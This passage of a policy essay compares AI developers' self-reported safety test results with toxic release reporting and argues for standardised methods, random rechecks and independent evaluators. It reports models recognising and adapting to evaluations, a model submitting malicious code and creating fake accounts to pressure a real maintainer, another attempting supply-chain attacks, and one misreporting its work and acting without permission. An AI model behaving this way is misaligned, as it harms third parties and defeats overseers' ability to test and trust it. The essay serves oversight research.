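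Local governments may have helped. A county that exceeds the limit faces stricter rules for its factories and can lose federal money for roads. Zou examined 346 cities and metropolitan areas and found that, on days when monitors were running, they were 10% more likely to issue an air quality warning, which asks people to pollute less.

The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) reached a similar conclusion. At sites that ran every third day, fine-particle pollution was about 9% higher when the monitors were off. At sites scheduled to run daily, it was about 4% higher on the days they missed. The published schedule cannot explain the gap at daily sites, because they have no scheduled days off. The auditors suggested that local agencies might switch monitors off when they expect bad air, but a storm or wildfire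 could also disable a monitor and make the air dirtier.

*What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) looked for deliberate shutdowns at more than 1,300 monitors and found suspicious clusters in 14 metropolitan areas. One monitor in Jersey City took a third fewer samples on days with pollution alerts.

The inspector general's auditors found no proof of bad intent at any particular site. However, *Watchdog warns industry could foil air pollution monitors* (Reilly, 2025) notes that their report mentions an unnamed Texas entity that used state data to time its pollution so that a nearby monitor would detect less. Among the sites with dirtier air on unmonitored days, 18% would have gone from meeting the federal standards to failing them if the auditors' estimates of the missing pollution had counted. EPA agreed to restrict access to the schedule and to use other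 measurements to look for suspicious sites.

Running monitors every day would solve the scheduling problem but cost more. According to EPA figures from 1993, a particle monitor cost about $41,000 a year if it ran daily and $21,000 if it ran one day in six. The tubes at refinery fences avoid this trade-off because they collect benzene continuously, so a refinery gains nothing by waiting for a day when nobody is measuring.

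### What it costs

EPA estimated that fence-line monitoring would cost coke plants about $107,000 a year, according to Song. US Steel, which had $1.4 billion in cash at the end of 2024, objected mainly to what would follow the measurements. The company said the benzene standard was too strict, and that finding and fixing leaks would be expensive and complicated at a coke plant with many miles of pipes and thousands of valves. Five Democratic senators, including both from Pennsylvania, told EPA that the requirements would cost too much, make American steel less competitive and do little for the environment.

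Repairs would probably cost far more than the samplers, as the industry says, but a plant has to pay for repairs only if it is leaking. At Clairton, the plant's own emissions estimates implied benzene levels well below those that regulators consider a concern. If the estimates had been right, US Steel would have had much less to fix. The cost of repairs is therefore a stronger reason to debate how strict the standard should be, or how long plants should have to meet it, than to oppose measurement.

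### The 2024 rules and the exemptions

The fence-line tests at 20 plants helped persuade EPA to extend monitoring beyond refineries. In 2024 it issued rules that would require permanent monitors at more than 130 plants by Song's count, mostly large chemical plants but also coke plants and steel mills. The Environmental Integrity Project counts 218 chemical plants alone. Chemical plants would have to monitor up to six substances, including benzene, vinyl chloride and ethylene oxide, and find and fix leaks if levels were too high. EPA expected the limits to reduce the number of people near large chemical plants who faced an unacceptable cancer risk from 90,000 to 3,000.

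In March 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would reconsider the rules. It also invited companies to email requests for two-year exemptions from these and other air pollution rules. ProPublica counted more than 180 facilities that had received exemptions, including 71 coal power plants. EPA said it had no part in the decisions and only forwarded the emails to the White House.

The Clean Air Act allows a president to grant such exemptions if the necessary technology is unavailable and national security requires them, but no president had used the power before. The White House argued that the rules required technology that does not exist. This is hard to accept for benzene monitoring, which refineries have been doing since 2018. The argument is more plausible for ethylene oxide, which is difficult to measure at low levels, and for some of the emission limits. Community and environmental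 groups have filed five lawsuits against the exemptions. In April 2026, two Democratic senators introduced a bill that would require the president to get Congress's consent.

By late 2025 about 50 chemical plants had exemptions, including the Dow plant in Louisiana and the Formosa and Indorama plants in Texas, all of which had recorded high levels in the fence-line tests. On 13 July 2026, the administration gave similar extensions to 20 more facilities, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Communities Face Broken Promises on Air Pollution Monitoring*. Chemical plants were due to start monitoring two days later. The refinery rule was still in force in spring 2026, according to Capital & Main.

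The 2024 schedule would make the first readings from chemical plants public in July 2027. If plants without exemptions keep to it, researchers will be able to compare plants that monitor with plants that do not, which was never possible with the original inventory. But the two groups will not be fully comparable, because the exempt plants asked for their exemptions and may be the ones that expected the worst readings. Researchers will also need to measure the air around the exempt plants, or they will have only those plants' own estimates.

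## How far do self-reported AI test results resemble toxic release reports?

Much like the exempt chemical plants, AI developers produce the figures on their own hazards, and for some of their models no one else has any. No published work appears to compare their test results with the Toxics Release Inventory, so this comparison is an inference from the two records.

A few writers have come close to making this comparison. *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* compares AI safety tests with chemical risk assessment. It describes a committee that told regulators to assess how harmful a chemical is separately from deciding what to do about it, because estimates of harm otherwise drift towards whatever policy people already favour. The essay applies the same concern to developers' arguments that a model is fit for release. *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure* discusses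 both the inventory and AI, but treats AI only as a tool for analysing environmental data.

Others have compared AI disclosure with disclosure in other industries. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) uses tobacco and fossil fuel companies as precedents, though some commenters objected that AI companies disclose more than those companies did. Stanford Law School's *California’s Disclosure Gambit* (2026) points out that financial disclosure did not prevent the 2008 crash and that nutrition labels have not solved obesity. This is a harsh test, since a label can be accurate and useful without ending obesity.

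*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of food labels. In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration took random samples and found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The agency later gave up random sampling, as did the Department of Agriculture. The paper is about what developers disclose about training data, but its example is discouraging for test results too, because an AI developer's tests are much harder to check than a tin of food, which a regulator can buy in any shop and send to a laboratory.

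### One model, ten attempts

A plant can often choose between several permitted methods that give different figures, and so can an AI developer. A result published in 2026 by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, shows how much the choice matters. The institute built a practice company network called The Last Ones and estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete the 32 steps required to take it over. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of its ten attempts, and averaged 22 steps.

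The model solved the test in 30% of its attempts and completed 69% of the steps on average. Someone could truthfully report either figure, or say only that the model had solved the test. On expert-level puzzles that test one hacking skill at a time, the same model succeeded 73% of the time. The institute published all of these results, but a reader who saw only one would get a different impression of the model depending on which it was.

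The number of attempts matters just as much. If a model has a probability *p* of succeeding on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in *n* attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

A later version of Mythos Preview completed the same network in six of ten attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The table shows the formula's results for both versions, assuming that their true success rates equal the observed ones.

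| Attempts allowed | Earlier version (30% per attempt) | Later version (60% per attempt) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 60% |
| 3 | 66% | 94% |
| 5 | 83% | 99% |
| 10 | 97% | over 99% |

A tester who tried the earlier version only once would have had a 70% chance of recording a failure. Over ten attempts, both versions almost always succeed at least once, so the improvement nearly disappears if the test records only whether a version ever succeeded. Ten attempts are also too few to measure the improvement well. If the two versions were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least as wide as three successes against six more than a third of the time.

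No single number of attempts is right for every test. An intruder who can easily keep trying needs to succeed only once, but for one who would be caught after the first failure, the success rate per attempt matters. Results also depend on scaffolding, the software and structure that testers build around a model. According to techUK, the institute's report on AI trends found that scaffolding remains a key factor in what models can do.

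Weak elicitation usually makes a model look less capable than it is, just as an overlooked leak makes a plant look cleaner. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) warn that a legal duty to disclose safety test results may deter some developers from testing rigorously. They also list careless or deliberate misreporting among the obstacles to any reporting system. Section 313 avoids the first problem only because it requires no new monitoring and lets plants estimate their releases.

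### When the test changes between models

A plant that switches to a lower emission factor can report a fall in releases without releasing less. AI developers change their measurement methods far more often. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it described the model as better aligned than its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that Astra kept more reliably to what people had asked and allowed it to do. OpenAI based this partly on a new suite of alignment tests. It also ran a simulation using more than 54,000 internal tasks from Codex, its coding agent.

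Comparing Astra with the previous model is good practice, much like a plant recalculating last year's figure when it adopts a new method. But the comparison goes back only one model. A reader who wants to know whether OpenAI's models have become better behaved over several years would have to combine results from different tests, which is no more reliable than combining the inventory's figures from before and after mines were added.

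AI developers have a better reason than plants to change their methods, because AI tests become less useful over time. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of whether a model can exploit software flaws. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored only 39.0% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, and 42.4% on a harder test, ExploitGym.

If OpenAI reported only the rebuilt test for its next model, a careless reader might think the company's models had become much worse at hacking. Keeping the old test would be no better, since every later model could also score 100%, however much more capable it was. EPA could partly correct its trend by counting only the chemicals that plants had reported every year, but that approach does not work for a test once models reach the maximum score.

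The gap between 100% and 39% has at least two possible explanations. The recent flaws may be harder, or the model may have seen discussions of the older ones during training. Shen and colleagues note that outsiders struggle to verify whether a model was trained on test material, because developers rarely let anyone see the training data.

### Which models and results get reported

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, is the closest AI equivalent to section 313. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Some duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the law firm ZwillGen.

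Like the inventory's thresholds, SB 53's threshold is based on an input, the computing used to train a model, rather than on what the model can do. A developer that learns to train an equally capable model with less computing could stop having to report, just as a plant can by using slightly less of a chemical. In January 2026, Stanford Law School thought that no existing model had crossed the threshold, but only each developer knows for certain how much computing it used.

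Plants report toxic releases every year, while SB 53 requires a public report only when a developer deploys a new or substantially modified model. A model that a company uses only for its own work does not trigger one. Large developers must give the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but SB 53 exempts those assessments from California's public records law.

The law is also vague about what a public report must disclose about tests. DLA Piper (2025) lists the minimum contents, which include the developer's website, a contact method, the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk. But Stanford Law School points out that the law does not define an adequate assessment or require any particular test. Like section 313's "reasonable estimates", this leaves the choice of method almost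 entirely to the company.

Plants at least all have to fill in the same boxes on Form R, whereas AI developers before SB 53 varied widely in what they chose to publish. In a July 2025 comparison, the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, found that one developer's 22-page technical report had nothing on safety tests. Another developer's 17-page model card had two pages on safety tests, eight on severe risks and half a page on tests by outsiders.

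### Rerunning a developer's test

Oregon's regulators found Boeing's mistake because they had the company's calculations. To check an AI result the same way, an outsider would need the test questions, the instructions and tools the developer gave the model, the number of attempts, and the scoring rules. Companies tend to publish results more readily than these details.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) examined which details of method developers include and omit, using three of the more thorough reports from spring 2025, for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Developers have a good reason to omit some details of chemical and biological weapons tests, because a full set of questions and answers might help the people the tests are meant to guard against. A plant that withholds its release calculations as trade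 secrets has a reason that is less to do with public safety.

Even published test results may not show how risky a model is. Transformer's *We need to know what’s happening with AI* quotes an independent analyst who had studied OpenAI's published biological tests of an earlier model, o1-preview. The analyst could not tell from them whether the model met OpenAI's own definition of "high risk", and doubted that OpenAI could either.

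Outsiders who do have the test may still lack the right model. The two versions of Mythos Preview had the same name but succeeded at different rates, so a researcher who repeated the test a few months later could get a different result even if nobody made a mistake. The public version of a model also has safeguards. OpenAI reports that, in its tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An ordinary user who tries to measure Astra's hacking ability will therefore mostly measure its refusals. To measure the ability itself, testers need a version from the developer with the safeguards off.

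AI test results are in one respect easier to check than reported toxic releases. A developer that keeps a copy of a model can let someone test it again years later, with better methods than existed at the time, whereas nobody can now measure the solvent that a factory released into the air in 1988, because it has since dispersed.

### A score has no unit

Plants report their releases in pounds, which are a poor guide to harm but measure a real quantity, so a reported figure can be wrong by a definite factor. Researchers can also add up the figures, compare plants, and use them in a model to predict what a monitor should detect.

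AI test results have no common unit, so ten runs on a practice network, 226 hacking challenges and a set of biology questions cannot be added together. A score of 40% on one test does not indicate twice the danger of 20% on another, and may not even on the same test. A model that solves the easiest 40% of problems could be harmless, while one that solves only the hardest 5% might do great damage.

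There is also no agreed way to turn a score into a risk. For chemicals, scientists study how the chance of illness rises with the dose, and regulators make explicit assumptions where evidence is lacking. This allowed EPA to convert a concentration of ethylene oxide into a cancer risk, and to raise the estimate thirtyfold when the evidence changed. Nobody has established a similar relationship between a model's score on a hacking test and the number of successful attacks that would follow its release. That number would also depend on who used the model and how well the targets defended themselves.

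This makes errors harder to define. The invented plant with leaking valves reported less than a third of what it released, so its figure was wrong. If a developer reports a score of 30% and a better-equipped team later gets 60% from the same model, the first figure may still accurately describe the first test. It was wrong only as an estimate of the most the model could do, and nobody knows whether 60% is the most either.

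### A few developers instead of 21,000 plants

Stanford Law School expects SB 53's main duties to apply in practice to five companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. So few companies would produce little data for statistical checks that need thousands of figures, such as comparing first digits with Benford's law.

Errors in AI test results are also less likely to cancel out than errors in toxic release reports. In EPA's first site survey, large errors at individual plants mostly canceled out in the total. With five developers, one badly run test could distort the combined results. People rarely need a total for AI, though. They want to know whether a particular model is dangerous, and the inventory is least reliable for individual plants.

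There are so few AI developers that someone could examine every one, whereas EPA's data-quality inspections reached only a tiny share of plants. The AI Security Institute tested more than 30 advanced AI systems within about two years of its founding in 2023. A regulator with a modest staff could read every system card closely, though the staff would need to understand the tests. To see more than the card, the regulator would need the companies' permission or a legal right of access.

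### Models that suspect a test

An AI system can change its behavior in response to a test, while benzene behaves the same way whether or not a monitor is running. The people who control pollution may still respond to monitoring. Zou found that air near part-time monitors was slightly cleaner on the days they ran.

In 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, according to the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). OpenAI's newer models can also often detect when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

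Anthropic tried to measure how often its models act on the possibility that they are being tested, rather than only consider it. An investigator reviewed records of each model's behaviour in tests, using tools that read the model's internal states, and a judge scored each record from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the system card's results as 43% of records at or above that score for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

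The post credits Anthropic with trying to measure this, but objects that the card barely estimates how the model's behaviour changed as a result. As a made-up example, suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of cases when it suspects a test and 10% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test 96% of the time during testing, testers will see misbehaviour in about 1.4% of cases. If it suspects a test only 5% of the time in ordinary use, the real rate will be about 9.6%, or seven times as high. But if the model behaves the same way whether or not it suspects a test, the 96% makes no difference.

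A test can also make a model look worse than it is, because a model that thinks nothing is real may behave worse than it would elsewhere. This possibility came up after a July 2026 hacking test by the AI Security Institute, in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project. It also created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer, who had nothing to do with the test, to accept the code. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says no real-world harm resulted.

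In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in a simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. But it also often attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models. They recommend that testers count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning treats the situation as a simulation.

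That advice makes bad results more informative than good ones. Misbehavior in a test indicates a problem whether or not the model believed it was being tested, but good behavior may reflect how the model usually acts or only that it noticed the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, but disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they were aware of the test.

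Air monitoring has no close equivalent to this dispute. When a fence-line reading was 37 times the predicted level, people could argue about the wind or the position of a tank, but they didn't have to ask whether the benzene behaved differently because it was being measured.

### Who gains from a high number

A plant rarely benefits from overstating its releases, although some did so to reduce the risk of fines. An AI developer, however, may benefit from overstating what its models can do. A perfect score on a hacking test is evidence of a danger to the public, but it is also advertising to companies that want to find flaws in their own software. OpenAI described Astra as "state-of-the-art" in areas including cybersecurity, professional work and science, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

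A developer also has reasons to want a low score on a dangerous ability, because a high one can delay a release, require expensive safeguards or attract regulators. Which motive is stronger probably varies between companies and tests, so readers can't assume that reported ability scores are generally too high or generally too low.

Tests of behaviour and safeguards are different because no company gains by making its model look deceptive or easy to misuse. Any bias in the claims that Astra is better aligned and refuses 91.5% of forbidden requests will probably make the company look better, which makes these claims more like a plant's release figures. OpenAI also chose the requests itself. It says it tests new models against ways round its safeguards that it found earlier, so to interpret the refusal rate, readers would need to know how many of the requests resembled attacks the model had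 already learned to refuse.

### Outside results and developers' own

Critics of the inventory can point to the fence-line tests, where measured levels were nearly always higher than predicted. Nobody has a similar count for AI. The few available cases suggest that outsiders and developers agree more about what models can do than about how those models behave.

One of these cases concerns GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI rated as its first model to reach the "Critical" level for hacking. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests by Irregular, a security company. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, or 38%, while GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 34, or 15%. Irregular used three sets of tests and found the largest improvement on this one, so the choice of test affects an outside tester's main result too. The result supports OpenAI's account, but Irregular worked with OpenAI on the testing, as the auditors in Gujarat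 worked with the plants that hired them before the experiment.

Agreement is also easier to reach on a high score than on a low one. Once a model has broken into a network, everyone can see that it is able to. To confirm that a model can't do something, an outsider has to try hard and fail, and someone else might still succeed later. Irregular's result is therefore little evidence that low ratings are accurate, and errors in low ratings would matter most.

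The evidence on behaviour is less reassuring. OpenAI said that Astra respected the limits of its tasks better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, written for the security company Socket, reports that independent tests found the model exceeding those limits. It tried to plant malicious code in software that other people maintain, much as Mythos 5 had.

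Both accounts can be true. If, hypothetically, one model oversteps its instructions in 10% of tests and its successor in 4%, the successor is better but still oversteps in one test out of 25. The developer's comparison with its own earlier model would be accurate, but a reader could not judge from it whether the new model is safe enough. Similarly, someone who lives beside a chemical plant cannot judge from the 54% fall in reported releases whether the plant is safe enough.

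### The model OpenAI did not release

Developers' own tests sometimes produce unwelcome results. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Zeff reported in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (*Wall Street Journal*, 2026) that the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without human help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and had not done, and more likely to push ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when that might be unsafe.

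This is good evidence that a model can fail OpenAI's tests and that the company will sometimes act on the result to its own disadvantage. Acting on a result in this way goes further than anything section 313 requires of a plant.

OpenAI's decision to shelve a model is weak evidence that the published results for other models are reliable, because people hear about a model that a company shelves but not about one that passed when it should have failed. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to be strict. A model that misreports its own work harms paying customers, who would probably have noticed, whereas a plant's benzene mostly harms neighbours who are not its customers. Companies have less reason to be strict about dangers to other people, such as a model helping someone build a weapon.

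The decision also shows that one model's results don't reliably predict the next model's. EPA looks for mistakes by comparing a plant's figure with the previous year's, which makes sense because a factory usually changes slowly. Earlier that month, OpenAI had presented GPT-6 Astra as a significant step forward in alignment, but its successor did worse on alignment.

SB 53 did not require OpenAI to publish the test results for GPT-6.1 Astra, because the duty to publish begins when a developer deploys a model. Outsiders cannot check those results unless OpenAI gives them access to the model.

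## What would the record recommend for rules on publishing AI test results?

Section 313 lets plants choose their own methods and keep their calculations rather than submit them, which explains much of the trouble researchers have had with the figures. A law on AI test results could avoid some of that trouble with little added burden. Nobody has tried such a law on AI developers, though, so the case for it rests mainly on how plants and their auditors have behaved.

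### Stating the method

Form R is a partial model for these rules. A plant may use any reasonable method to estimate its releases but must state which kind it used, so readers can judge how far to trust the number.

Beside each AI test score, a developer could print the number of tasks, the attempts allowed at each, the tools and time the model had, the scoring rules, and whether the safeguards were on. Every developer should report the same items. Shen and colleagues recommend a common format and a single website for disclosures about training data. They point to California's privacy disclosures, which had no standard format and which one critic called "functionally useless".

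A developer required to state its test method could still switch to a better one at any time, as long as it disclosed the change. This would address the usual objection that AI testing is too immature to standardise. Anthropic argued in July 2025 that rigid government standards would be counterproductive for this reason, and EPA's outdated emission factors support that argument.

### When the test changes

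When developers state their test methods, readers can see that a test has changed, but not how the change affected the score. Suppose a developer reports that its new model succeeds at 12% of dangerous tasks, down from 20% for its predecessor, and adds that it changed the test in between. The developer might advertise this as a 40% reduction.

The missing number is the new model's score on the old test. If that score is *x*, the fall of eight percentage points splits into two parts:

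12 − 20 = (x − 20) + (12 − x)

The first bracket is the difference between the two models on the old test. The second is the difference between the two tests for the new model.

| New model's score on the old test | Change due to the model | Change due to the test |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | −8 points | none |
| 16% | −4 points | −4 points |
| 20% | none | −8 points |
| 23% | +3 points | −11 points |

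Without a rerun, a reader cannot tell which row applies, or even whether the new model is more or less capable than the old one. The 12% is still the new model's result on the new test, but comparing it with the 20% is meaningless.

Knowing what changed narrows the range. For example, the tasks might be the same, but the old test allowed two attempts at each and the new one allows only one. If every task is equally hard and the attempts are independent, the new model would have scored 1 − 0.88², or about 23%, on the old test. If it always solves the same 12% of tasks and always fails the others, it would still have scored 12%. The true figure is between these two, so the new model could be better or worse than its predecessor, and the developer has to run the old test to find out.

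If the rerun gives 23%, the whole improvement came from the change of test. If it gives 12%, the fall is real on this test, although the model may have refused more often or recognised the test instead of losing the ability. The number of tasks also matters. With 50 tasks in each test, the scores of two equally capable models facing equally hard tasks would differ by at least eight points about a third of the time, but with 500 tasks this would happen less than one time in a thousand.

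Old tests can stop measuring improvement, as ExploitBench did once GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on it, which is a good argument against requiring developers to rerun them indefinitely. A developer that has kept a copy of the old model can run it on the new test instead. If the models can be compared on both tests and the results disagree, perhaps because the tests cover different skills, readers need to see both comparisons.

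### Publishing the working

Oregon's records settled the question of Boeing's chromium, but outsiders still cannot judge Vantage's revisions without its calculations. For an AI test, the equivalent of those calculations includes transcripts of what the model did in each attempt, which can show whether a failure was a near miss, a refusal or the result of a tool crash.

The main objection to publication is the need for secrecy, especially for tests on biological weapons. Any questions the developer published could also end up in a later model's training data. Kolt and colleagues propose "differential disclosure", in which some recipients see more than others.

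Anthropic (2026) proposes a similar approach in a policy framework published in June. An outside evaluator would see the unredacted reports, have access to the company's most capable models, and publish a review of whether the redactions were appropriate and whether the evaluator disagreed with the company's main conclusions. Under Anthropic's standard, someone who reads only the public version should reach a similar conclusion about the level of risk to someone who has seen everything. This standard is demanding, but the public would have to trust the evaluator's judgment that a report had met it.

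Long reports do not solve this problem. Anthropic's model cards and risk reports run to hundreds of pages, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September 2026 that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". In *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Ball (2026) seized on the remark as an admission that a long report can still be incomplete.

### Rechecking at random

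EPA mostly questions plants whose figures look odd, and ProPublica contacted plants that looked dangerous. Neither approach is good at finding a figure that is wrong but looks ordinary. A random sample gives every figure the same chance of being checked, and the error rate in the sample can be used to estimate the rate among the figures nobody checked.

US food regulators learned a lot from randomly sampling vitamin labels, but then stopped doing it. Shen and colleagues argue that this effectively left food labelling to the companies. Between 1998 and 2008, the Food and Drug Administration won only two court injunctions over misleading labels.

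A checker could pick results from a system card at random and rerun them on the developer's stored copy of the model. If a card contains 100 results and ten are badly wrong, rechecking ten gives a 67% chance of finding at least one of the errors. Rechecking 20, the same share as in the Gujarat experiment, raises that chance to about 90%. But if only one result is wrong, rechecking 20 will miss it 80% of the time. The checker should therefore always rerun the most important results, such as those on biological weapons, and pick at random from the rest.

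Finding enough people to check the results is difficult. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal under which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, would have to evaluate models before release. Developers could release a model anyway if CAISI missed its deadline, so the requirement's effectiveness would depend on CAISI's staffing. Random checks ease the problem because a small team can examine a few results properly instead of skimming them all.

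### False figures and revised ones

When EPA penalises a plant, it is almost always for filing nothing, so a careless number is safer for the plant than a missing one. The AI proposals try to avoid this. Anthropic's 2025 plan included a ban on lying about safety frameworks, partly so that existing whistleblower protections would apply. Its 2026 framework extends the ban to intentionally false or materially misleading statements about required tests and disclosures. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, published in August 2026 by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would require developers to report regularly on how far they have automated their own AI research. Developers would face penalties for knowingly false statements in those reports or for failing to keep records.

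Rules against deliberate misreporting do not cover a developer that chooses the most flattering of several permitted tests. Kolt and colleagues also suggest penalties for negligent misreporting, which could cover a developer that made little effort to bring out what its model can do. But developers might then test less to reduce their risk of being penalized.

A success rate is hard to prove false, so penalties should attach to facts that stored records could prove, such as whether a developer reported the best of ten attempts as if it were the only one, or left out a worse result. The penalty also has to be large enough to deter. Shen and colleagues note that California's training data law carries penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, while an honest disclosure could expose a developer to far more expensive copyright claims. Anthropic proposes scaling penalties with a company's global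 revenue.

Developers also need a way to correct honest mistakes openly. Residents noticed Vantage's revisions only because they had kept an earlier download. A public log would have shown the old figure, the new one, the date and the reason. Neither Anthropic's framework nor ARI's includes a log of changed test results, although one would take little effort to keep.

A log could backfire if companies left mistakes uncorrected to avoid public embarrassment. The greenhouse gas evidence is mildly reassuring, since public companies corrected their figures more often, both up and down, after the SEC took an interest. ARI would also protect developers that find and correct their own filing errors in good faith.

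### Who picks the checker

In Gujarat, auditors reported more honestly when plants no longer chose or paid them, though the experiment changed other things too. Anthropic recognises the same danger in AI and calls it "evaluator shopping". Its basic requirement would still let a developer pick its own evaluator, as long as the evaluator had no financial interest in the company. Anthropic lists random assignment and pooled funding only as further steps governments could take.

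ARI proposes stricter rules. It believes no healthy market in private verifiers exists yet, so federal staff would do all the examinations at first. Later, a developer would also choose an accredited verifier for each type of risk. If the market matured, the government could assign a second verifier in place of its own examiners, but it would always do some examinations itself. Developers would pay into a fund run by the regulator, and no verifier could earn more than a set share of its revenue from one developer.

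A marked difference between two assessments would prompt a review. Somewhat like a back-check, this would discourage a verifier from being lenient with its client, because the verifier would know that someone else was examining the same thing. If the revenue cap counted side contracts, it would also help with the problem in China, where cities signed such contracts with the firms that ran their air monitors.

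In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposes going further by giving outside evaluators continuing access to the company, much like an employee's, as some bank supervisors have. They would examine how the company trains its models as well as the finished product. They might therefore find an unwelcome test result that the company had never published, which rechecking published results could not reveal. Amodei (2026) reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has since begun working with such evaluators. But this arrangement is voluntary, whereas a bank cannot choose its supervisor.

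The November essay proposes making embedded evaluators compulsory for all the leading developers. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that the essay also proposes mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that California unveiled its own proposals for independent monitors in November.

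Developers can reasonably object that an assigned evaluator may know less than one they would have chosen, and that giving each additional outsider access to an unreleased model creates another way for someone to steal it. Anthropic's framework would require evaluators' security to match their access. That would protect the models but shrink an already small pool of qualified evaluators.

### When to publish

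Reports tied to a model's release leave out models that a company keeps for its own use. The proposals have moved steadily towards covering them.

| Proposal | When developers would report | Models used only inside the company |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2025 | When they deploy a model or substantially revise it | Not specifically covered |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | When they release a more capable or less protected model, and at least every six months | Covered in the six-monthly report if substantially riskier than released models |
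| ARI, August 2026 | When they release a model, with regular risk reports and quarterly filings on automated AI research | Covered, but the quarterly filings are mostly confidential |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Whenever they begin training a frontier model or start using one internally | Covered, with sensitive details going to evaluators or regulators |

Tying reports to a release also puts the testers under pressure, since the rest of the company is waiting for them to finish. A fixed schedule avoids this but can leave a long gap between training a model and reporting on it. According to Stanton, Anthropic now waits 14 days after training a model before using it for research on improving future models. If Anthropic finished training a model just after a six-monthly report, the model could help to build its successors for about five and a half months before the next report.

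Amodei's proposal would close that gap, but a company that is just starting to train a model has nothing to test. It would have to predict the model's abilities from those of earlier models, and a new model can behave worse than its predecessor, as GPT-6.1 Astra did. An early assessment therefore can't replace later test results.

Companies will object that early reports would reveal their plans to competitors. Filing the reports confidentially would prevent this, and ARI would publish summaries of the parts on safety, evaluation and oversight. But outside researchers, who found many of the inventory's errors, would see only the summaries.

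### Is publishing enough?

Anthropic argued in 2025 for starting with disclosure, since agreed standards might take years and disclosure would meanwhile give policymakers evidence on whether to regulate further. The inventory supports much of this argument. Nobody had a national figure for toxic releases before 1987, and ProPublica could investigate Boeing's error only because the company had reported a number. An unverified test result likewise gives outsiders a specific claim to dispute.

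The inventory gives less support to the hope that disclosure will lead to verification. Nearly 40 years after the first reporting year, plants still keep their calculations private and EPA still checks few of them against measurements. Anthropic changed its position much faster, and its June 2026 framework describes transparency alone as "not sufficient" for advanced AI. ARI and Amodei would both go beyond verification and let the government stop a model that was too dangerous, with courts or a defined procedure to limit that power.

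Shen and colleagues are more sceptical of disclosure itself. They describe three ways in which rules on disclosing training data fail, all of which could apply to test results. The rules may require the wrong information for their purpose, as the inventory does when residents want to know their risk and it tells them how many pounds of a chemical were released. The information may go unchecked, or it may be accurate but change nothing.

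Shen and colleagues use the example of sesame to show that a rule can also produce too much disclosure. After US food makers had to declare sesame as an allergen, more products listed it, because companies were less likely to be penalized for over-reporting than for under-reporting. Some plants filed unnecessary Form Rs for a similar reason. An AI developer could warn that all its models might be dangerous, which would be legally safe but uninformative. Shen and colleagues still want governments to use disclosure, but with a clear purpose for each rule and an agency with the money to enforce it. They also want journalists, academics and nonprofits to interpret the results.

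### Objections to a mandate

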